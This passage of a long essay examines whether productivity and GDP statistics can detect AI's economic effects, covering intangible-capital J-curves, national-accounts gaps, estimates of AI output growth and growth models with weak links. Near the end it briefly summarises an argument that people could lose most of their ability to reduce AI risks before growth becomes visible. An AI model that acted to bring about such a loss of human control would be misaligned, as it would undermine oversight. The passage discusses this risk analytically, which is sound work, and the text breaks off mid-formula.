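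A company can be worth more than its visible assets because it has little competition. This extra value benefits shareholders but adds nothing to what the economy can produce, and the share-price method would still count it as capital. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rule this out by assuming perfect competition. Comparing companies within the same industry and year, or following the same company over time, removes some of the differences in market power. It does not help if the companies that spend most on research or software also gain the most market power from doing so.

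National figures also cannot show whether high profits come from monopoly or from a return on uncounted capital. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, found that capital income, such as corporate profits, had been unusually high since 2004, but either cause would produce that result. Evidence about costs would distinguish the two better, because a firm with a lot of uncounted capital must at some point have paid people to create it.

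Investors can also misprice companies. If they overpaid for companies that use AI, the method would count the excess as hidden capital, and economists would adjust productivity upward because of a stock-market bubble. The almost exact match between ordinary assets and their market value is some evidence that investors were not overpricing everything. But the estimated value of a dollar of R&D varied substantially from year to year. The amount of training and reorganization behind research seems unlikely to have varied as much, so some of the variation was probably due to changes in investor sentiment.

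### Syverson's doubts about mismeasurement

In a 2016 paper, published in a journal in 2017, Syverson argued against blaming mismeasurement for the slowdown in American productivity growth after 2004. This seems at first to contradict the J-curve that he helped to develop. Without the slowdown, GDP in the third quarter of 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion higher, and Syverson asked whether statisticians could have missed that much. The highest estimate of the internet's uncounted value was about a third of that sum. For mismeasurement to explain the whole slowdown, labor productivity in the digital industries would have had to rise 363 percent in 11 years. Productivity growth had also slowed in more than two dozen other advanced economies, and the slowdown was no larger in countries that made or used more digital technology.

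Those tests concern products that people get free or that improve faster than price indexes show. The J-curve concerns investment inside firms, so the two papers can both be right. Their findings on the slowdown also agree. Official TFP growth fell by 1.23 points between 1995–2004 and 2005–2017, and counting hidden capital increases the fall to 1.49 points.

An error that lowers measured growth by half a point every year makes the economy look poorer than it is, but it can neither create an apparent slowdown nor hide an acceleration. Only an error that grows can do either. The J-curve can therefore explain disappointing productivity figures since the arrival of AI only if hidden investment is lowering measured growth by more than it did before.

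### Plants that really lost output

Some of the early dip may be a real loss. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, with performance data for tens of thousands of businesses. Plants whose AI use was one standard deviation more intensive had TFP about 1.3 percent lower than otherwise similar plants. Using another method, the researchers estimated a loss of about 44 percent for plants on the margin of adopting AI, but they do not regard this as typical of all adopters.

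McElheran and colleagues attribute the losses to costly adjustment and "not just mismeasurement". Plants that adopted AI accumulated more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Older plants did worst, and about half of their loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked well. A plant that dismantles a good system before the new one works produces less, so better measurement would not remove the loss.

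The losses were temporary for most surviving plants. Among younger plants, heavier AI use was associated with about 2 percent higher labor productivity growth between 2017 and 2021. This supports the view that reorganization raises productivity only after a delay, although the comparison leaves out plants that closed, and the data mostly cover systems older than today's language models. The findings also mean that weak productivity figures during AI adoption could be partly correct, in which case a government that added back the whole dip as hidden investment would overstate productivity.

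### A theory that fits weak and strong figures

The J-curve can seem impossible to refute because it can attribute weak productivity to firms investing in hidden capital and strong productivity to firms benefiting from it. For example, the economist Alex Imas's running review of the evidence, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026), gives the J-curve as one reason why gains in individual workplaces might not appear in national figures. An update in March 2026 treats upwardly revised national figures as a sign that the gains are arriving. Both readings may be right, but other evidence is needed to tell whether the United States has left the dip, because the J-curve could have explained the national figures whichever way they moved.

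The model makes predictions that could fail, mostly about firms. It predicts that companies adopting AI will spend a good deal of staff time on training and redesign, and that the companies that spend the most will later outgrow similar companies that spent little. If surveys and payrolls showed little such work, or if the heavy spenders never pulled ahead, the J-curve would be a poor explanation of weak AI productivity. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest a related test, in which a technology does not count as general-purpose at a given time if investment in it is creating no economically significant intangible capital. That test depends on an accurate estimate of intangible capital, so the estimate should not rest on share prices alone.

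At the national level, the strongest evidence against the J-curve would be hidden investment leveling off with no later pickup in measured productivity growth. The model does not specify how soon that pickup should come, so a government could wait a very long time for national data to prove the theory wrong. Syverson writes that the understatement can last well over a decade, and in August 2026 he thought it was too early to say where AI was on the curve.

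### What a faster rollout would do

AI may show up in productivity statistics sooner than the older technologies did. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, steam took nearly 50 years to appear in the American figures. A firm can buy access to an AI system in minutes, without the wiring and new buildings that electric motors needed, but buying access does not reorganize the firm. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that only 22.8 percent of American plants reported any AI use in 2021, and that the most common obstacles were cost and the lack of a suitable use. Syverson describes adoption since then as rapid.

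Faster adoption would shorten the dip but also deepen it. Suppose that reorganizing around AI takes hidden work worth 10 percent of one year's output in total, and that this work rises steadily to a peak and then falls steadily. If the process takes 20 years, the peak is 1 percent of output, and the rise lowers measured productivity growth by about 0.1 points a year for a decade. If it takes four years, the peak is 5 percent of output, and the rise lowers measured growth by about 2.5 points a year for two years. Measured growth is then about 2.5 points too high for the next two years. Going five times as fast makes the annual error 25 times as large. (This leaves out the extra output from the new capital, which would soften the dip.)

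In the four-year case, the productivity figures could fall just as the economy began to transform, when a government would be watching for a rise. But the dip depends on people leaving work that statisticians count. If AI systems did most of the redesign at little cost, firms would give up less recorded output and the figures would fall less.

An understatement of 0.57 percentage points a year, the average for 1995–2004, could hide most of the recent pickup in American labor productivity growth. It could not hide explosive growth, and neither could the smaller error that Nordhaus considered.

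A finance ministry that sees weak productivity figures during heavy AI adoption should therefore not conclude that AI is having no effect. It would learn more by finding out how many people firms have moved from production to reorganization. If that number later falls while measured productivity surges, part of the surge comes from those people returning to recorded work. The ministry would be wrong to project the surge forward, since in the imaginary firm's case productivity grew 13 percent in year four and did not grow in year five.

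## The view that the national accounts do not capture AI

The J-curve is about training and reorganization, which firms carry out themselves. Some specialists in national accounting think statisticians also have trouble measuring AI products, including those that customers buy. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) argue in *Making AI Count* that conventional statistics show a transformation only after long lags, because statisticians must first update their classifications, surveys and even concepts to fit the changed economy.

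Some of AI's value never enters GDP, which can make growth look slower than it is. Other AI activity is counted in GDP but not identified as AI, so total growth is correct but the accounts don't show how much of it came from AI.

### One AI service in four transactions

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant for $240 a year. When a household subscribes, statisticians add $240 to consumer spending and GDP. If the assistant improves and still costs $240, they should treat the improvement as a price cut in the price index and record more real output. Their usual methods for making this adjustment work best for products with stable, visible features, such as cars. Coyle and Poquiz doubt that these methods can keep up with a service that changes quickly and in ways that are hard to observe.

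Most people who use AI do not pay for it. In May 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard plan and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so about 4 percent of users were paying. When someone uses the assistant free of charge, statisticians record no household consumption. If the company buys $5 of electricity to serve that person, the electricity adds $5 to GDP but the AI company's value added falls by $5, so GDP does not change. Coyle and Poquiz list several fixes, including valuing the free service at what it costs to provide or at the price of the paid version. For this user, the first would add about $5 to consumption and the second $240.

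A free service can even lower GDP. If someone asks a free chatbot for legal advice instead of paying a lawyer $300, recorded output falls by $300, at least until they spend the money on something else.

Firms buy AI as an input. Say a bookkeeping firm pays $240 for an AI assistant and sells $10,000 of bookkeeping. GDP includes the $10,000 but does not add the $240, because the price of the bookkeeping already covers it. If the assistant lets the firm serve 5 percent more clients, GDP rises by $500, and statisticians credit the gain to bookkeeping. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) give a similar example in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, in which a software company pays $25 for an AI code generator and sells a $100 program. Any gain in productivity should end up in the company's profits, where nobody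 can separate it from the rest. Often firms do not buy the AI separately either, because it comes as part of an office suite or a search engine.

Finally, a firm might use the assistant to write software that it keeps for years. Statisticians usually value this kind of investment by what it cost to make. If the software used to take $50,000 of programmers' time and now takes $10,000 plus the $240 subscription, recorded investment falls from $50,000 to $10,240, although the software is the same. A price index that showed software becoming 80 percent cheaper would correct real investment, but one based on programmers' wages would not. Coyle and Poquiz see the same problem with advertisements, music and films that AI can produce for almost nothing.

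### AI activity under other names

Industry classifications sort businesses by what they mainly produce, but AI production spans several industries. Chips belong to manufacturing, models to software publishing or research, and data centers to computing services. The BEA's supply and use tables, which trace products from the industries that make them to the buyers, have thousands of categories. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) points out that the tables distinguish three types of blade for powered circular saws but have no category that contains only AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers have grown enough to make up a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output, but the accounts record that growth as growth in software.

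Britain has no industry code for AI either. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) used experimental methods to identify AI companies and counted more than 5,800, with £23.9 billion in revenue and £11.8 billion in value added. These figures do not measure what hospitals or banks gain by using the companies' products.

Surveys of users are of limited help because they typically ask whether a firm uses AI, not how much it spends on it. A firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot and a firm that has handed most of its work to AI would both count as users. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) reported in July 2026 that, among British businesses with at least ten employees, the share using AI had risen from about 12 percent in late 2023 to about 35 percent. The average number of types of AI technology used by each adopter rose only from 1.4 to 1.6.

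This scattering does not lower GDP, but it makes AI's contribution hard to identify. Economists can try to infer AI's effect from differences between industries, as in the BEA paper *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. In its main model, AI is associated with higher productivity and lower use of inputs, but the results are less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

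The BEA's usual remedy is a satellite account, a supplement to the national accounts that gathers data on one activity spread across many industries. BEA staff choose the relevant product categories, estimate how much of each belongs to the activity, and then calculate the activity's output, employment and contribution to GDP from the supply and use tables. The hard step for AI is estimating its share of each category, since the same category can include chips for AI and chips for washing machines. Highfill and colleagues suggest using company reports or buying private data, because new government surveys would take many years.

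In June 2026 the BEA's director, Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of the year, covering activities such as data center construction, algorithm development and energy use. In late November the BEA still listed them as planned. It now called the subject "super intelligence" because a presidential order had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch. Even an established satellite account can be slow to appear. The BEA published its digital economy estimates for 2022 in December 2023, according to its *Digital Economy* page.

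### The 2025 accounting standard

Most countries follow the System of National Accounts, an international rulebook that the United Nations revised in 2025. The 2008 version counts software and research as investment but does not mention AI. The new version classifies AI as a distinct type of software. It also counts digital data that firms use in production as an asset, whereas the 2008 version counted databases but excluded the information in them.

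Counting data will raise measured investment. But statisticians will value the data mainly by what it cost to collect and organize, and Coyle and Poquiz note that better AI can make the same data more valuable at no extra cost. Rented AI may also remain hard to identify in the accounts. According to the United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation*, reviewers complained that the draft of the new rules did not explain AI services, and the proposed response was to mention them under cloud computing.

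A new rule affects a country's statistics only once that country applies it, and Britain still calculates GDP under the 2008 system. ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, last revised in September 2026, is a plan for a supplement that has not yet been produced.

The United States has long declined to apply an international guideline for recording the exports of companies that design goods at home and have them made abroad. This now matters a great deal for AI because Nvidia designs chips in America, pays contractors in Asia to make them, and sells them abroad to companies that build servers. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) gives the example of a chip that Nvidia pays $10,000 to have made and sells for $40,000, and that an American data center then buys inside a server for $50,000. The BEA subtracts the whole $50,000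 as an import but records no export for the $30,000 that Nvidia added. Epoch AI estimates that such omissions made American GDP growth look about 0.3 percentage points too low over the past year. The productivity figures have the same gap because they rely on the BEA's output data.

An error of 0.3 points is almost half as large as the recent pickup in American labor productivity growth. The error comes mostly from one company, and fixing it would not require judging how good an AI model is.

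### How AI output can grow more than 2,000 percent a year

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) instead estimates AI output from the computing that produces it. Anton Korinek wrote the survey of growth theory with Trammell, and Patrick McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada. Their calculation for the United States has three steps.

1. **Compute spending.** They start with the electricity that AI data centers use, work out how many hours each type of chip ran, and multiply the hours by what the chip costs to rent. This gives $90.5 billion for 2024 and $219.2 billion for 2025, or 2.42 times as much.
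2. **Chip efficiency.** Newer chips do more computing per dollar. Measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, computing grew 3.14 times in 2025, so each dollar bought about 1.30 times as much.
3. **Algorithmic progress.** Better algorithms get more out of the same computing. Korinek and McKelvey assume that half of all computing goes to inference, which means running finished models for users, and half to training and research. The computing needed to train a model of a given quality falls by nearly two-thirds a year, so the same amount goes about 2.8 times as far.

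For inference, they instead track the lowest price at each level of performance on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. The price per token, a fragment of a word, fell about 97 percent a year, so each year a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens. But answers to test questions became about 2.2 times as long each year, so a dollar bought only about 16 times as many answers. Better chips account for a factor of 1.30 of this gain, which leaves a factor of about 12.3 for algorithms and anything else that lowered prices.

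The multiplication for 2025, with rounded factors, is:

| | Inference | Training and research |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute spending | × 2.42 | × 2.42 |
| Computing per dollar | × 1.30 | × 1.30 |
| Output per unit of computing | × 12.3 | × 2.8 |
| Quality-adjusted output | × 38.5 | × 8.9 |

The average of 38.5 and 8.9 is 23.7, which corresponds to output growth of 2,271 percent. A simple average gives too much weight to the half that grows faster. The BEA's index formula for GDP would give a factor of about 18.5, or growth of 1,750 percent. The equal split is also a guess based on anecdotal reports. If inference took only 30 percent of the spending, growth under the simple average would fall to about 1,680 percent.

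To turn this output into what they call AI GDP, Korinek and McKelvey imagine that every data center and AI laboratory sits on an island that imports its electricity and labor from the human economy:

AI GDP = training compute + AI services revenue − data center labor − electricity − AI services labor

For 2025, this gives an AI GDP of about $250.7 billion (109.6 + 164.4 − 0.4 − 11.9 − 11.0), similar to the revenue of American passenger airlines. Few of these numbers come from companies' accounts. Services revenue, for example, is 1.5 times the estimated cost of inference computing, a ratio based on data about AI companies' profit margins. AI GDP grew 145 percent in 2025 in current dollars. After adjustment for quality, it grew 2,658 percent, faster than AI output, because the imported electricity and labor grew much more slowly.

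The gap between those two growth rates comes from the price index used as the deflator. Applying other deflators to the same growth in compute spending gives very different results:

| Annual fall in AI prices | Growth of AI output in 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 142% |
| 25% | 223% |
| 50% | 385% |
| 80% | 1,111% |
| Korinek and McKelvey's estimates, equivalent to about 90% | 2,271% |

According to Korinek and McKelvey, official price indexes rarely fall by as much as 20 to 30 percent a year, even for semiconductors. If a statistical office found a 25 percent annual fall, it would report a growth rate one-tenth of Korinek and McKelvey's from the same spending.

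### What the extra capacity is worth

Korinek and McKelvey's deflator measures what models can do on standard tests, which may differ a good deal from what customers gain. Suppose a law firm spends $1,000 a year on AI that checks each of its contracts once. If the price falls 94 percent, the firm can get the same checks for about $60, or keep spending $1,000 and check every contract 16 times. Quality-adjusted output would rise 16-fold in the second case, but the sixteenth check would probably find very little. Timothy Taylor similarly objects on the economics blog Conversable Economist that extra speed and power may be worth less and less to users beyond some point.

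The paper's own figures show how far capacity and value can diverge. At 2023 prices, the AI GDP of 2025 would be worth $31.2 trillion, about as much as the American economy produces in a year. Customers bought that much AI only because its price had fallen, and they presumably used much of it for things that had not been worth doing before.

Another problem is that a better price index for AI that firms buy as an input would not by itself raise real GDP. If the index shows that the bookkeeping firm's $240 now buys 16 times as much AI, the AI company's real output rises 16-fold, but so does the bookkeeping firm's real input of AI. GDP subtracts such inputs from output, so the two changes cancel. Real GDP should rise only if the firm does more or better bookkeeping, which statisticians will already have counted if they measure bookkeeping well. As with Nordhaus's airlines and their computers,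 the new index would only move productivity growth from the buyer's industry to the maker's.

The cancellation fails when statisticians measure the final product badly, as they often do in public services, where they may value output by its cost. It also does not apply to AI that households buy or that counts as investment or an export, because the price index then affects GDP directly. Suppose household spending on AI rose from 0.1 to 0.24 percent of GDP in one year, about as fast as compute spending grows. This would add about 0.2 percentage points to real GDP growth if AI prices fell 25 percent, and about 0.6 points if they fell 94 percent and statisticians updated the spending weights every month. The choice of index could therefore hide or create a change in measured growth as large as the recent productivity pickup, but nothing close to explosive growth.

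Korinek and McKelvey calculate that real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the quality improvements in AI had passed straight into final output. They present this as an upper bound and say that mismeasurement of AI is not yet large enough to change the headline figures materially. They also accept Syverson's conclusion that mismeasurement of earlier digital products was too small to explain the productivity slowdown.

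They are concerned about the future. Better chips and free websites could raise output only through people who had limited time to use them, so the unmeasured gains stayed modest. AI might replace those people, and its capacity could then turn into output much more directly. Buyers would start comparing its price with a worker's wage instead of with the price of last year's model, so the price might stop falling.

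If they are right, the growth rate of quality-adjusted AI output is a poor early warning. It was above 2,000 percent in both 2024 and 2025 while the wider economy grew at an ordinary pace, and it doesn't indicate when that would change. The price of AI and the money spent on it could be more informative. If spending kept doubling after prices stopped falling, that would suggest customers were finding valuable uses for the extra capacity, although a chip shortage could produce a similar pattern for a while. Spending also needs no quality adjustment. If AI GDP kept growing 145 percent a year in current dollars, it would rise from $250 billion in 2025 to about $3.7 trillion in 2028, more than a tenth of today's American economy.

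### The case for an AI satellite account

Korinek and McKelvey want statistical agencies to publish such figures in an AI satellite account, without changing the official definition of GDP. A finance ministry that makes ten-year forecasts needs to know how fast AI might reduce the taxes it collects on wages. It also can't estimate what a tax on AI would raise without knowing how large the AI sector is. Central banks need similar information, because a sudden gain in productive capacity might require different interest rates. Measuring output from computing would also count free use, which never appears in revenue.

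They want agencies to start while the sector is small, because changes to national accounts are slow. Statisticians took decades to start recording research as investment after first proposing it. Even readers who reject the 2,000 percent figure have reason to accept this argument, since data on spending and raw computing would be useful without any adjustment for quality. An account of AI production would still not show whether the firms that buy AI become more productive or need fewer workers. Even with perfect price indexes for AI, real GDP might understate a transformation because of how economists define GDP.

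Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, but wrote the paper as a fellow of the Peterson Institute for International Economics and a professor at the University of Virginia. The AI developer Anthropic announced the institute in March 2026 to study AI's risks and economic effects, and company co-founder Jack Clark heads it, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic sells the kind of service whose growth the paper measures, which is a reason to check the paper's assumptions carefully. Korinek and McKelvey state them openly, and ask for better data on how companies divide their computing between training and inference and on what they earn from it. AI companies already have these numbers, and a statistical agency that could collect them every quarter would no longer have to infer the industry's size from its electricity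 use.

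## The view that measured growth can stay ordinary during a transformation

Some growth theorists think AI could take over most work while measured growth stays close to its usual range. One argument is that the work AI cannot do would hold back the whole economy, so real GDP would grow slowly because output really was growing slowly. The other is that output of almost everything could rise very quickly while real GDP growth stayed low, because people moved their spending to the goods whose output grew slowly. A government watching GDP would be badly misled in the second case but not in the first.

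### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back production "weak links". Their production function is:

output = (*a*₁ × task₁^((σ−1)/σ) + *a*₂ × task₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Each *a* is the importance of a task. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which means that no amount of one task can fully replace another. With two equally important tasks and σ = 0.5, the formula becomes:

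output = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ task₁ + 0.5 ÷ task₂)

Suppose a clinic produces care from diagnosis, which AI does, and treatment, which nurses do. The nurses never get any faster.

| Diagnosis | Treatment | Care produced | Share of spending on diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 200 | 100 | 133 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 182 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 199.8 | 0.1% |

A thousandfold increase in diagnosis doesn't quite double the amount of care. Diagnosis also becomes so cheap that almost all the money goes to nurses, so any further growth depends on them. Spending shifts toward the work that improves slowly, and overall growth falls toward that work's growth rate. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. Statisticians who reported slow growth at the clinic would be right, because patients wouldn't be getting much more care.

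Jones and Tonetti also work out what would happen if machines did some tasks in unlimited quantities and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share *s* of the economy, then:

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

At their preferred σ of 0.3, unlimited software would raise GDP by less than 1 percent, because software is only about 2 percent of the American economy. Cognitive work that could be done remotely might account for a third of the economy, and unlimited amounts of it would raise GDP by 19 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of a related essay by Jones, includes the same figure. If that gain arrived over ten years, it would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth only for that decade, which would be noticeable but far from explosive.

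The 19 percent gain depends heavily on σ. At 0.5 the gain would be 50 percent, and at 0.75 output would more than triple. The calculation also assumes the displaced office workers stay idle. If they moved into the tasks that still needed people, output would rise further.

There is decent evidence that σ is low. Most studies find that the elasticity between capital and labor is below 1, and σ should be lower still, because the capital-labor elasticity also reflects firms' ability to hand whole tasks over to machines. Jones and Tonetti also point to computers. The share of American business income going to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent even though computing power grew enormously, as happened with diagnosis in the clinic example.

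### How slowly growth accelerates

Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas, and new ideas make further automation possible. In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the other, the whole economy automates like the computer industry, where the gap has been 9.5 points.

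If AI continues the old pattern, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been without the acceleration. If everything improves like computers, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In newer slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) puts growth in the fast case at 13 percent by 2040. The fast simulation starts at more than 4 percent a year, a pace the United States has not sustained in the 2020s, so its dates already look too early.

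Productivity figures would work reasonably well as a warning in the fast simulation, since growth would be far above normal for decades before the explosion. In the slow simulation, growth would rise too gradually for anyone to detect the change for a very long time. Jones and Tonetti ran the slow simulation under three assumptions about the last few tasks. Growth eventually explodes if machines can do all of them, and approaches 19 percent a year if the share left to people shrinks toward zero without reaching it. If people must always do about 3 percent of tasks, growth falls to the pace at which people themselves improve, about half a percent a year. The three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, so even perfect data from that period would not show which one the economy was on.

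Slow growth would give governments time to prepare for faster growth, but might not give them time to prepare for harm. Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI and may speed up the risks, because damage to a single link can break the whole chain.

The simulations rest on a rough measure of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one by a given year. They call this measurement "heroic". If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

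Critics mostly object to how the model treats the future. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that ideas in the model improve all tasks together, whereas real firms would have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also has no digital workers and no AI that improves AI. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) includes an incentive similar to the one Coey describes. In its model, machines learn from data and investment favors the tasks with little data. The spread of automation outweighs cost disease even when tasks are poor substitutes, and production eventually runs entirely on capital.

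In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts that σ may be low but doubts that people will be the weak links for long. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. Bayesian Investor expects AI and robots to outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires by about 2030, and expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Energy and other physical inputs would then be the main limits.

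This disagreement is mostly about when machines will be able to do the last tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, unlimited automation of half the economy raises output by 35 percent. Automating 90 percent of it multiplies output by 2.7, and automating 99 percent multiplies it by 7.2. Most of the gain comes at the end, so modest growth during the earlier stages is weak evidence about later growth.

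### If AI doubled the workforce every year

In his draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, asks what standard economics would predict if there were no weak links. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical work through a robot.

Cunningham starts with 100 million AI workers in the United States, whose number doubles every year. In a common textbook formula, output depends on labor to the power of two-thirds and capital to the power of one-third. Cunningham writes in the draft that a doubling of all labor would raise GDP by a third each year, but under this formula it would multiply GDP by 2^(2/3), a rise of 59 percent. Growth would start lower because the roughly 160 million human workers don't double. The first doubling of AI workers would raise output by 24 percent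 and the second by 34 percent. The extra output would also pay for more machines and buildings, so GDP would soon roughly double every year, until land, energy or minerals ran short.

Slow adoption would not hold growth back for long. Suppose that potential output doubles every year, and that each year the economy closes only 3.5 percent of the gap between actual and potential output. Cunningham considers this rate very conservative, since it would take 20 years to close half of a fixed gap. Starting from no growth, actual output would still grow about 4 percent in the first year, 10 percent in the second, 21 percent in the third and 37 percent in the fourth. This would certainly show up in the statistics, but a government that dismissed the first year as an ordinary boom would have very little time left to respond.

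Cunningham's calculation shows how much depends on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that the last human tasks will disappear slowly. It doesn't refute their model, in which growth also explodes once machines can do everything.

Cunningham also considers people who insist on human teachers or therapists. Their preference would affect how much income goes to workers, but Cunningham argues that output of every other good would still double every year. Even if it did, real GDP might not double.

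### Food and string quartets

In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) argues that technology could transform the economy without much effect on real GDP growth. The argument depends on the fact that real GDP growth weights each good by its share of spending.

A hypothetical economy produces only food, and its output grows 5 percent a year, so real GDP does too. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and once concerts are established, their number grows 1 percent a year. People can enjoy only so much food, so as it becomes abundant they spend a growing share of their income on music.

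The table is based on one version of Trammell's example, in which spending on food falls about 4 percent a year relative to spending on quartets.

| | Share spent on food | Share spent on quartets | Real GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before quartets | 100% | 0% | 5.0% |
| When spending is evenly split | 50% | 50% | 3.0% |
| 25 years later | 27% | 73% | 2.1% |
| 50 years later | 12% | 88% | 1.5% |
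| 100 years later | 2% | 98% | 1.1% |

Everyone has as much food as they would have had without the quartets, plus music, so they are better off. But in the 50 years after spending is evenly split between food and music, real GDP roughly triples, whereas in an economy with only food it would have grown about twelvefold.

If the quartets then disappeared, real GDP would fall further. People would have the same food as if nobody had invented quartets, but real GDP would be much lower than in that case. Economists call this path dependence, because real GDP depends on how the economy changed over time as well as on what it now produces.

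Real GDP avoids this problem if people facing the same prices buy goods in the same proportions, however rich they are. The order in which goods improve then makes no difference. Jones and Tonetti's production function works this way, which is why real GDP gives the right answer for the clinic. But in reality, the rich spend a smaller share of their income on food than the poor do. Trammell therefore thinks real GDP would still be path-dependent even if statisticians priced every free app and every improvement in AI perfectly. Productivity has the same defect, because statisticians calculate it from real output.

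GDP still seems to work as a measure of progress because people usually compare it across countries or across years. Life is nearly always better in countries with a higher GDP, and most countries are better off than they were a century ago. Those comparisons don't show that, of two possible futures, the one with faster GDP growth would be better or more technologically advanced.

The new goods can eventually grow quickly too. Trammell describes an economy in which every good eventually becomes free and unlimited. The *Canterbury Tales* is a rough example, since anyone can now open as many digital copies as they like. By the time a good becomes free, people have moved their spending to newer, scarcer ones. Output of each good explodes at some point, but real GDP grows at a constant rate throughout.

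### Objections to the argument

Readers raised several objections to an earlier version that Trammell published in February 2025. One thought the example was just cost disease, since the result came from people's preferences and would be the same if the slow-growing good had always been available but nobody had bought it at first. Trammell agreed that the mechanism was basically the same. But economists usually apply cost disease to work that only humans can do, and people who expect full automation reply that no such work will remain. Trammell argues that new goods could slow measured growth even if machines did everything.

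The same reader asked why AI should change people's spending any more than electricity or computers did. If AI only moved the economy faster along its existing path, the growth rate should rise. Trammell replied that a technology able to automate all production would probably also create goods that nobody would otherwise have made. Even at 30 percent growth, the economy would soon be thousands of times larger, and people that rich might want very different things.

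The reader also suspected that the result required extreme differences between goods. Trammell answered with the example of the economy in which output of every good grows explosively and people value all goods in the same way. Another reader thought much would depend on whether AI's new products needed a lot of human labor, as new products often have in the past. Trammell replied that measured growth could stay modest even if output of the new products grew very fast.

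These replies show only that ordinary measured growth is possible, not that it is likely. In the 2025 discussion, Trammell said that it would be surprising if the effect of new goods outweighed the direct boost from automation, and that new goods could also speed up measured growth.

By August 2026 Trammell gave even odds that growth would peak at no more than ten times its current rate. That includes a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, would permanently limit growth. Ten times the current rate is about 20 percent a year, which was Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity, so even the lower half of Trammell's forecast can include growth well above normal. If machines did take over everything, Trammell's central guess is that growth would be about a million to ten million times faster than today's. Trammell starts from the fact that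 an octopus can produce 250,000 offspring in a year, and uses it to suggest how quickly machines might copy themselves.

### Reading a quiet GDP figure

Trammell's argument makes normal growth figures less reassuring. If GDP growth had a 5 percent chance of staying normal during a transformation, observing normal growth would lower a 10 percent estimate that one had begun to about half a percent. If that chance were 50 percent, the estimate would fall only to about 5 percent. A surge in GDP would still be informative, because the argument gives no reason to think a surge without a transformation is more likely.

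A government that tracked individual goods would still see the quantity of food growing 5 percent a year when food barely affects the total, but it would also get false alarms. An alarm based on computing power would have been on for the past 50 years. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, while American income per person has kept growing about 2 percent a year.

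Valuing goods at a past year's prices does not help either, because it gives enormous weight to anything that has since become cheap. In Trammell's example, the oceans turn into orange juice. GDP measured at the old price of juice would then be extremely high, although life inland would have changed little.

Trammell doubts that any single number could replace GDP and suggests choosing a measure for each question, such as energy use for how quickly humanity is consuming physical resources. For living standards, *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) uses the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying and assumes that they pay more when their lives are better. By this method, the lifetime well-being of Americans may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, while conventional calculations suggest that it roughly doubled. But if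 the right interest rate is 4 points higher than the one used in the paper, well-being has fallen by more than half. A measure that sensitive may help historians rethink the past 80 years, but a finance ministry could not use it to detect whether something unusual had happened in the past year.

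## The view that the decisive changes come before the growth

Even a perfect measure of growth would be a poor warning if the decisive change came before the growth. Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that this could well happen with AI. The essay is about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That point might come years before any visible disaster, for example when a company finishes training a dangerous system. People would probably lose this ability gradually rather than in a single day.

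Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from advances in AI, but perhaps from different advances and after different delays:

date of faster growth = arrival of AI that can raise growth + time it takes to spread

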